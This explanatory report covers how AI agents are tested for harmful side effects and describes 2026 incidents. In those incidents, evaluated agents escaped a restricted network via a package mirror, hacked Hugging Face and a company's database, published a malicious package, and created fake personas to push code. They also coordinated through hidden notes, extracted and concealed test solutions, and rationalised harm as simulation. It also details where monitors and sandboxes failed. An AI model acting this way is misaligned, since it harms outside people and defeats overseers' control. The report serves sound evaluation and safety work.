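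To score these tests, the tester can save the state of the environment before the run and compare it with the state afterwards. Any change outside an agreed list counts as a side effect, whether or not the agent finished the task. The comparison will miss actions that leave no trace, such as reading a private file or trying a password that fails, so the tester also needs a log of every tool call. The tester also needs to read the agent's final message to see whether it discloses what the agent did. OpenAI found models that fabricated replacements for lost records without telling the user, and a check for missing files might pass this as a success.

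Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and causes side effects in 20% of them, while another completes 80% and causes side effects in 1%. Ranking by task success would place the first agent higher, although many users would prefer the second. On the impossible tasks, a reported success is a sign that something went wrong.

Testers should withhold some tasks from the people who design the safeguards. Anthropic's new detection and blocking measures stopped every case in its October report, according to The Tribune. But Anthropic knew about those cases when it tested the measures, and unfamiliar ones would be harder to catch.

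### Results from 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now report tests of this kind. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 cover agents that bypass explicit denials, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions. The Claude Mythos Preview figures below come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, and those for the hacking exercise come from Anthropic's review of the summer incidents.

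| Test | Model | Rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless actions, overall failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Destructive actions in the coding tool Claude Code, with prefilling | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
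| | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

The newer models did better on each test, but failure rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of one test and around a fifth of another from the same card. In the second, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output themselves, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling can put a model partway into a bad course of action, so the result is better evidence of whether the model will turn back than of how often it would start. Mythos Preview was also the model that ran commands on the university's server, so a failure rate below 1% on a prepared test did not rule out surprising behaviour elsewhere.

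In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about whether the 30% figure would hold on the real internet.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded, in a test and in real use, to warnings they came across during long tasks. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

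The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But recognising the test alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models they were in a test, performance did not change significantly. When they named the right objective or a wrong one, the results moved substantially, in opposite directions.

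Models that made the wrong guess Infobae describes, that the test was about resisting prompt injection, succeeded 22.8% of the time. Those that correctly inferred it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. A genuine warning and a planted instruction can look very similar, since both are text the agent finds while working that tells it to change what it is doing. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions may therefore make it more likely to ignore a real warning. A developer who improves resistance to injection should rerun the tests for unrequested actions, in case the model now does worse on them.

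The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often any of them would ignore a warning.

### From rare incidents to a general rate

The October cases show that these models sometimes take such actions without an attacker, but not how often. Anthropic presented them as examples, and its search method affected what it found. In a passage quoted by PJ Media, the company says it began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was meant to be off, then extended the search to other cases where Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked for incidents as serious as the summer ones, found none, and then searched for milder cases.

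In its search for serious incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. That is one run per 69 million transcripts scanned, or one per 1.3 million reviewed. Neither rate is the chance that an agent will misbehave when it has internet access and a task it can't complete, because nobody knows how many of the transcripts involved that situation.

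The rate was far higher in a more uniform situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise with live internet access and no cyber safeguards. That is about one run in five, though this count included milder actions than those targeted in the search of 481 million transcripts. The figure should not be applied to very different uses, such as a shopping assistant.

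The incident counts are also uncertain, and should be read as minimums, because a search finds only what its methods can recognise. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that turned out to have internet access and to contain the fourth incident. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake.

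Public collections of incidents are also biased towards companies that disclose more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance may exist only because Anthropic publishes more. Comparing companies by their number of known incidents would penalise those that search hardest for incidents and disclose the most.

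Monitoring real use gives a better denominator, as long as the unit is clear. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitors detected Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task. If a task took 200 completions, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of a circumvention, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. The true share could be much lower, because circumventions probably cluster in a few tasks, or higher if the monitors miss some.

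Repeated testing can find rare behaviour, but it can miss behaviour that is rarer still. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, which helps reveal uncommon actions. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of showing it. A product that handles a million similar tasks a day would produce around 100 such actions daily. If the action can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong person, a clean result from 1,000 runs is weak support for letting the agent act without approval.

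## Testing on the live internet, a restricted network or a simulated web

To measure how often an agent takes harmful actions, testers have to run it many times, and each run needs an environment for the agent to act in. Without an internet connection, the agent can't send a false tip to a real police force, but it also can't look up a software flaw published last month, so the test may understate what the agent could do once connected. An open connection solves that problem but could harm people who never agreed to take part. The risk is greatest in capability tests, because testers switch off a model's safeguards to see its full ability.

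### Four kinds of test environment

An agent's requests reach real websites on the live internet, but a restricted network limits them to destinations the tester has approved. Testers can also show the agent saved copies of real pages, or build a simulated web whose sites have working forms and accounts but involve no one outside the test.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Risk to outsiders |
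|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Highest | Poor, because sites change and earlier runs leave traces | Highest |
| Approved destinations only | High, if the task needs nothing else | Moderate, because approved sites also change | Lower, but an approved site may accept posts or pass requests on |
| Recorded pages | High for reading, low for anything interactive | Very good | Very low if the isolation holds |
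| Synthetic web | Depends on how well the testers build it | Very good if every run starts from the same state | Very low if the isolation holds |

Recorded pages work well for testing how a model responds to text. Nawal and colleagues used them in their refusal experiments to keep the wording identical across conditions. But a recording contains only what somebody saved. If the agent follows an unexpected link or submits a form, it gets no sensible response and may conclude that its tools are broken. The test then measures how the agent handles broken tools.

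Restricted networks let agents do more, but they are harder to seal. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes a restricted network that the company used for hacking tests. Agents could install software from an internal mirror, a service that fetches packages from public registries so that agents never contact the registries directly. Some tasks also let agents load web pages through a cache with centrally set rules. The mirror needed its own internet connection, and agents eventually used it to get out of the restricted network.

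A list of approved sites also does not restrict what an agent can do on them. Testers might well approve GitHub because it hosts so many programs, but GitHub also lets users post messages and propose changes to other people's software. An agent that only needs to download tools should not be able to do either.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during hacking tests. The agents had got online in three ways.

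AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models, with the developers' misuse classifiers switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had come close and that human vigilance, not any technical barrier, had stopped them.

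What happened had more than one cause. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope. But some agents that had all the necessary instructions also went outside the scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

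Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that had internet access by accident. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

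In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

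OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in the package mirror to gain internet access that OpenAI had neither granted nor left open by mistake. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

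The agents wanted answers to ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the mirror. Most of these agents had already worked out the correct answer from the test's published code. But they had also read that a correct answer was not enough, because the grader would check how they got it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

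| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | AISI gave them access | A connection was open by mistake | Agents exploited flaws in a restricted network |
| Extent | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Three organisations, in six of 141,006 runs | Hugging Face, another outside service and OpenAI's own research systems |
| How the organisation found out | An alert about outgoing traffic | A review of old transcripts | A security alert, 11 days after the agents got back online |

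About 8% of AISI's runs involved unsanctioned actions, as did roughly one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The two rates are not comparable because in every AISI run the model had internet access and a hard exercise, whereas Anthropic counted every run, across many tests, in which Claude might have been able to get online.

OpenAI missed several chances to act sooner. Its agents first left notes for each other in the mirror on 12 May and reached the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. The mirror crashed in early July. OpenAI blocked the known flaws and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*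 (2026) reports that OpenAI has since conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI asked outside investigators METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks of missed warnings.

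Beyond these three cases, Axios reports that Meta has said one of its models hacked a real system during testing. OpenAI has disclosed further incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the supply chain for evaluations is flawed, since one outside company had built all the tests in Anthropic's cases. Of the three cases, that explanation fits Anthropic's best, because OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own environment and AISI had intended its agents to be online.

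### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told they had no internet access, so they assumed that real systems were part of the exercise, which Anthropic described as arguably reasonable. The company also saw an encouraging pattern, because only the newest of the three models stopped.

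By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. A wider search had found a fourth case, the January attack by the early Claude Opus 4.6 that could not leave its exercise, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. These were biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

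The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from Mythos 5. Anthropic took the tool results that the model had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time. It attributed 72% of the results to a simulation and did not consider the question for the rest. Part of this gap may exist because Anthropic asked the copies whether the system was real, which would make them think about it more than Mythos 5 did while busy with its task. But that can't explain why Mythos 5 so often gave the wrong answer when it did consider the question.

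Habit also seems to have played a part. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points just before its harmful actions and added a reminder to stay within scope, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of an hours-long run may therefore have little effect by the end, although Anthropic tested gaps of no more than three turns.

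The encouraging pattern was not reliable either. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again in only about one run in twenty, so the single good outcome on the live internet was very weak evidence about the model.

Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. The revised explanation matters because isolation is only available during testing. A model that explains away signs of real harm could do the same in a product that is meant to have internet access. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to hack anything.

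### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests after the July incidents and wrote new rules before resuming them. The rules, published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), apply to Anthropic and to every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, tests run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Evaluators should check this isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

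The rules also require the prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope. The prompt should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A misconfigured network would make the claim false, which may mislead the model about its environment, but the instruction would still apply.

Evaluators must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that are stuck tend to look for one elsewhere. This is dangerous in a capability test with an open connection. The exception is a task that testers deliberately make impossible, in a sealed environment, to check for unrequested actions.

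During each run, a monitor given the exercise's scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes outside that scope. AISI is introducing similar live monitoring. It will also require testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building finer network controls for its hacking exercises, like those its other tests already had.

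OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A check against a known incident is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a new one. The company later switched off live internet access during training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026).

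In its investigation, OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with protections that had been missing, using the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A tester who has to switch off misuse filters to measure ability might still be able to keep other protections, such as instructions about scope. The tester would need to measure whether this lowers the ability scores.

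In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access across all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its August default had applied to hacking tests, but the unintended actions it reported on 9 October had also happened during ordinary web tasks. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also dropped some public tests or moved them offline.

### The case for live testing

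If a developer never tests a web agent on the live web, customers will run the first live test, without the developer's monitoring and perhaps without knowing it. A closed environment also contains only the problems that its builders thought of. The builders of a practice website probably wouldn't have included the flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found on a university's server.

Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website was fake. A model trained only on fake websites would never encounter a case where this excuse was wrong.

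These reasons justify some live testing, but not live hacking tests with the safeguards off. A developer could first measure the model's full ability in a closed environment. It could then test the finished product on the live web with its safeguards on, starting with read-only access and moving on to forms and accounts belonging to the developer or to consenting site owners. A monitor should be able to stop the agent at any point. Anthropic's August rules would permit something like this. When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic first works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

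This approach does not measure how well a model without safeguards could attack real systems whose owners have not given permission. Human security testers normally accept the same limit, because breaking into a stranger's computer is illegal even for research. This limit may make the ability scores too low, and developers should allow for that when they decide how strong a product's safeguards need to be.

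### Google's synthetic web for Chrome

A better imitation of the web would reduce the need for live tests. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes one the company built to test auto browse, a feature that lets an agent operate the Chrome browser. Google considered the live web unsuitable because it changes constantly and because agents taking thousands of actions across hundreds of sites could do harm. It also wanted every run to start from the same clean state.

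Putting all the fake sites under one test address would have been simplest, but users rarely give an agent a web address. Someone who asks for the latest episode of a podcast on YouTube expects the agent to work out that it should go to youtube.com. If the prompt instead sends it to an address containing "fake-sandbox-sites", the agent may suspect a test and do things it otherwise wouldn't. Google found that such addresses easily had this effect.

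Google therefore lets the agent request the real address. The browser runs in a sandbox, which captures the request before it leaves and sends it to a local program called a proxy. The proxy returns a generated site instead of the real one.

Chrome would normally block this interception, because criminals intercept traffic in the same way. Browsers check a site's identity using a certificate, which must come from an authority the browser trusts. Since Google controls the sandbox, it can install its own authority in the test browser. The proxy then creates a certificate for each site as the agent visits it, and Chrome shows the page without a warning.

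A model can also tell that it is being tested if a site feels static or unfinished, so Google has a team of AI agents build its test sites. A person describes what users should be able to do on the site. One agent turns this description into a specification, which for a shop might include a working cart, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. Another agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in a browser, click through it and report faults until the coding agent has fixed them.

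Controlling every page also helps Google with injection tests. Google can hide an attacker's instructions in a page's text, in an image or in the labels that describe its buttons, at any step of a task. No real site has to host the attack, so other visitors can't come across it.

The method probably suits browser agents better than hacking agents. An agent that works only through web pages will see a familiar address and a page that loads normally. One with a command line could examine the certificate and notice that an unfamiliar authority had issued it. Mythos 5 looked for such clues during its attack on the real internet, but it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities and wrongly took this as evidence that the environment was staged.

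### Answers found online

A model that can search the web may find the answers to its test there. Developers can reduce the older problem of test questions leaking into training data by filtering the data, but filtering doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test.

Finding answers online can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions without looking up the answers, but the answers to half the questions are online and it always finds them. If it solves 40% of the rest, it will score 70%. A developer who compared this with the model's offline score of 40% would conclude that browsing had greatly improved its ability, but most of that gain would vanish on new questions. Something similar happened when deep research found published solutions to its hacking exercises.

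Deep research came across those solutions while searching. The ExploitGym agents broke through security controls to reach theirs, and OpenAI says the attempt to look up solutions was a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident. Models can also find solutions without a web connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions from METR's test environment and tried to hide that it had done so. METR found more attempts to cheat by this model than by any other publicly tested model, and considered the resulting performance figures practically worthless.

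Testers can easily block the website that hosts a test, but copies and discussions of the questions may exist elsewhere. New questions work better as long as they remain unpublished. Testers can also read the search logs to find which runs turned up an answer. Discarding those runs would bias the score, because they may not be typical of the rest, so it is better to repeat the affected questions after blocking the pages that contained the answers.

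Agents can also leave answers for each other. During AISI's test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used them. If a later run builds on an earlier one, the two are not separate measurements, and the success rate may rise during the test even though the model has not changed. According to Mediafax, OpenAI raised the same concern about notes its agents left for each other during training and added that such notes can give an agent the benefit of more computing power than its developer intended. Resetting the environment after every run prevents agents from passing on information only if the runs share no service that agents can write to, and OpenAI's agents all shared the package mirror.

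### Models that suspect a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users, or hide what it can do. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on tests of dangerous capabilities. It might do this because a person told it to, or on its own initiative, for example to improve its chances of release.

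The effect went the other way in the summer incidents, when Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation and acted as though nothing it did could hurt anyone. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and also found that models behaved worse in tests, where they ignored warnings more often. So a model may behave better or worse in real use than it did in a test.

Simulated tests are hard to interpret when the model believes they are fake. Like the newer models, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise only when it believed that some part of the exercise was fake. In 76% of the runs where it took such actions, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The environment was in fact fake, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have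 stopped in a real situation or would always find a reason to carry on.

Simulated tests can still reveal differences between some models. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. Anthropic had deliberately trained another model in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. All the models faced the same simulation, so the artificial setting alone can't explain the difference.

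Researchers usually estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model's answers also depend on who it thinks will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply.

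Anthropic's reruns with edited evidence are more informative. In one, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A tester who read only the model's reasoning would have thought that the more realistic environment had solved the problem.

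A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, as OpenAI points out, because newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool results, invented data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. A developer that reuses last year's synthetic web for a new model needs to check again how often the model detects that it is simulated, and whether the test results still match what the model does in real use.

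## Choosing the tests for a given deployment

A developer with a realistic and well-sealed environment still has to decide which tests to run in it. No budget covers every test, and most of the runs in a standard set may test for harms that a particular product can't cause. It makes more sense to start from the product. The developer lists what the system can reach, traces how each item could lead to harm, picks tests for those routes, sets the number of runs, and writes down before testing which results would permit release.

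### Listing what the system can reach

A list of the tools that the developer switched on is a start, but other features of a deployment also affect its risk. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up an early checklist of nine variables:

- scale: how many users there are, how many copies run at once, and how many applications people build on the model
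- use restrictions: whether the developer prohibits some high-stakes applications
- generality: whether one model serves many purposes or each purpose gets a narrower version
- autonomy: whether the system carries out tasks or only answers questions, and how long its chains of actions can be
- tool use: web browsing, telephone calls, code execution, control of robots, calls to other software, and lasting memory
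- depth of access: whether users can reach all of the model's capabilities or train it further
- oversight and moderation: how closely the provider watches the outputs, and whether it filters them
- global planning: whether the model sees many users' conversations at once and could plan across them
- adjustments to the model: whether the developer releases a smaller version or tries to train dangerous capabilities out

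Scale matters most when the developer chooses the number of test runs, since even a rare failure will happen many times across a million users. Global planning is possible whenever many copies of a model can write to the same service, even if the product handles each user separately. The OpenAI agents that left each other notes in a package mirror had acquired something like this ability by accident.

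For current agents, the developer should also list everyone whose text the model could read, and everything users can add, such as another account, a folder of files or a browser extension. A model with access to a user's mailbox may also be able to get into accounts that nobody connected, by resetting their passwords.

### From affordances to tests

For each item on the list, the developer asks who could cause harm through it and how. If the agent has a mailbox, the user could send scams, a stranger could plant instructions in a message, and the agent could delete something it was only supposed to sort. Each route needs its own tests. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action an affordance could enable and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For instance, a wrong entry in a shared calendar could set off automatic bookings and payments.

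The table works through the procedure for one model in three products.

| | Chat only | Read-only research assistant | Browser agent with email and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Exchanging text with the user | Chat, web search, page fetching, the user's uploaded files | All of these, plus a logged-in browser, a mailbox and a saved payment card |
| What users can add | Pasted documents, and their own work in carrying out advice | Private files, and programs that act on its reports | More accounts, browser extensions, standing instructions |
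| Main routes to harm | Help with a crime; bad advice | The same, plus current facts about a target, answers distorted by planted text, and private data leaking through web requests | The same, plus stolen email, fraudulent or mistaken payments, and messages or deletions nobody asked for |
| Capability tests | The model with the best tools available and its safeguards off | The same results | The same results, if the test included similar tools |
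| Propensity tests | Refusals of plain requests | Refusals after reading relevant pages, with searches scored separately | Refusals scored on tool calls; impossible tasks; instructions to stop before paying |
| Safeguard tests | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, and injections that alter answers or leak files | Adaptive attacks on the whole product, including its approval prompts |
| Restrictions to check | No output triggers an outside action | The fetching tool can't submit forms or send private data out | The spending cap and the list of permitted payees hold |

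The three products share one set of capability tests, so the developer runs the most demanding tests only once. The other rows list more tests from left to right, but the chat window still needs tests of its own because its users have web browsers and can carry out by hand what the model describes.

The research assistant can do damage even though it is read-only. It combines private files with pages written by strangers, and it can leak data through the web addresses it requests. A developer could drop the tests for such leaks if the fetching tool could open only pages from a fixed collection.

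The browser agent's column is long, so its tests need an order of priority. It is reasonable to test irreversible and expensive actions first, so payments to new recipients come before calendar entries. Likelihood also matters, so an attack route that anybody can try by sending an email deserves more test runs than one that requires a stolen password, unless the second could do far more damage.

### Tools the developer never supplied

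The table applies when the developer controls which tools the model gets. The developer gives up that control when it sells access through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests directly to the model. Customers write the surrounding software and may connect the model to a hospital database or a trading account. Tests that use only the developer's own tools would then cover just one of thousands of possible products.

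A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can't do any of these things or take the model back. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a refusal test on the original model is weak evidence of how the versions run by malicious users will behave. Sharkey and colleagues recommend against publishing weights unless an audit can show that the risks are small enough.

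Capability tests for an interface or an open model should use the strongest tools that outsiders could plausibly attach, whether or not the developer sells them. If the model is open or customers can train it further, testers should also train a copy to bring out the dangerous skill being tested. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this training can give an approximate upper limit on what users could achieve with prompts alone.

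Even this may be too low, because people will keep building tools after the test. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that uses other models, released later, as its tools. A developer can't test with software that doesn't exist yet, but it can require a larger safety margin for weights it can't recall once they are released.

### Testing only the most permissive configuration

A developer with several products to test might test only one configuration, with every tool switched on and every safeguard switched off. This shortcut relies on the nested sets described earlier, in which adding affordances never shrinks what a system can do. A dangerous capability that is truly absent from the widest configuration must therefore be absent from every narrower one within it.

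A test configuration can stand in for several products only if it contains everything in each of them. If one product runs code and another sends email, testing each separately doesn't cover a third that does both. The developer would need to build a test system with both tools, even if nobody plans to sell that system.

The argument also concerns a system's ability, but testers can observe only its performance. A model with forty tools may choose badly among them, or fill its input with tool descriptions and lose track of the task. It could then score lower than it would with three tools, even though its true ability is at least as great. For example, the scientific wrapper DrugAgent more than halved GPT-5.2's score on a science test, so treating the wrapped score as the model's ceiling would have badly underestimated its ability.

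Testers can do a quick check by repeating part of the capability test with fewer tools. If the score goes up, they have not drawn out the model's full ability in the wide configuration, and they should improve the prompts or tools before relying on that result. If the score stays the same or falls, the shortcut of testing only the wide configuration looks more trustworthy, though the testers may have missed the same ability in both configurations.

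No such ordering exists for refusals and safeguards. A system with fewer tools may be more willing to help with harm, as the bare model was in four of Lee and colleagues' 20 pairings. Many of those differences were small, but the shortcut works only if the widest configuration is always the worst, which isn't guaranteed.

A narrower product could be less safe for ordinary engineering reasons. The developer may include a long passage about fraud in the browser agent's instructions but leave it out of the research assistant's, because the research assistant can't pay for anything. A filter that checks the results of tool calls won't check a document that the user pastes into the chat. Removing a tool may also leave the agent unable to finish its task, and blocked agents sometimes look for another way to finish, as Anthropic's October cases showed.

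The shortcut therefore works for the capability row of the table, but the propensity and safeguard tests have to run on each product.

### Combinations of affordances

One product can have many configurations if its users can switch features on and off. Suppose the browser agent has five such features: web browsing, code execution, file access, email and payments. That makes 2⁵ = 32 configurations. At 3,000 runs per configuration, each kind of test would take 96,000 runs to cover them all.

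Software engineers deal with this problem using covering arrays, which are small sets of configurations that together contain every combination of a few settings. A pairwise array includes, for any two features, at least one test with both on, one with both off, and one with each on alone. According to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, five on/off features need only six tests to cover every pair of settings, and ten to cover every triple. Here is one array of six:

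| Test | Web | Code | Files | Email | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | on | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | off | on | on |
| 5 | on | off | off | off | on |
| 6 | on | on | off | off | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But web browsing and email are on together only in the first test, where payments are on too. If the agent behaves badly only when it has web access and email but no payments, these six tests will miss it. An array of ten tests that covers every combination of any three columns would include that case. Neither array has to include the plain chat window with everything off, so a developer would probably want to add it as a baseline.

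The number of tests saved grows with the number of features. Ten on/off features have 1,024 configurations, but six tests cover every pair and twelve cover every triple. Some applications have many more settings. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents a framework for testing language model applications, describes a feature set too large to cover fully. One of the methods it used for comparison was based on four-way combinations.

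The method assumes that most faults depend on only a few settings. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that for most software packages, tests covering combinations of up to six settings are enough to find all errors. That evidence comes from ordinary software, and language models may behave differently. Ordinary faults also tend to appear every time the settings that trigger them are used, while an agent may fail in only one of 500 runs under identical settings. Each configuration in the array therefore needs many runs. If 3,000 runs without a failure are split evenly over the six configurations, each has 500, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above about 0.6% for that configuration.

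### How many runs

For a test with no failures, the calculation resembles the one for repeated attacks. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough independent runs to bring the chance that all n of them are clean down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n comes to 2,995. The "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n, which gives nearly the same answer without logarithms. Medical researchers use it too, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people in which nobody suffered the suspected side effect, but warns that seeing no cases does not mean the treatment never causes it.

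A test of 3,000 runs without a failure puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At that limit, a product that handles a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The real number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Ruling out more than ten failures a day would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

A few test runs give very weak guarantees. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act alone after a person has approved ten of its actions without finding a fault. Ten such approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

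If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total, instead of 2,995, to keep the limit at 1 in 1,000. A developer who fixes the fault has a new system and should start counting again. The developer also shouldn't keep repeating the test until a series has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a series of 3,000 runs has about a 5% chance of having no failures, and a developer who tries twenty series has a 64% chance of getting at least one such series.

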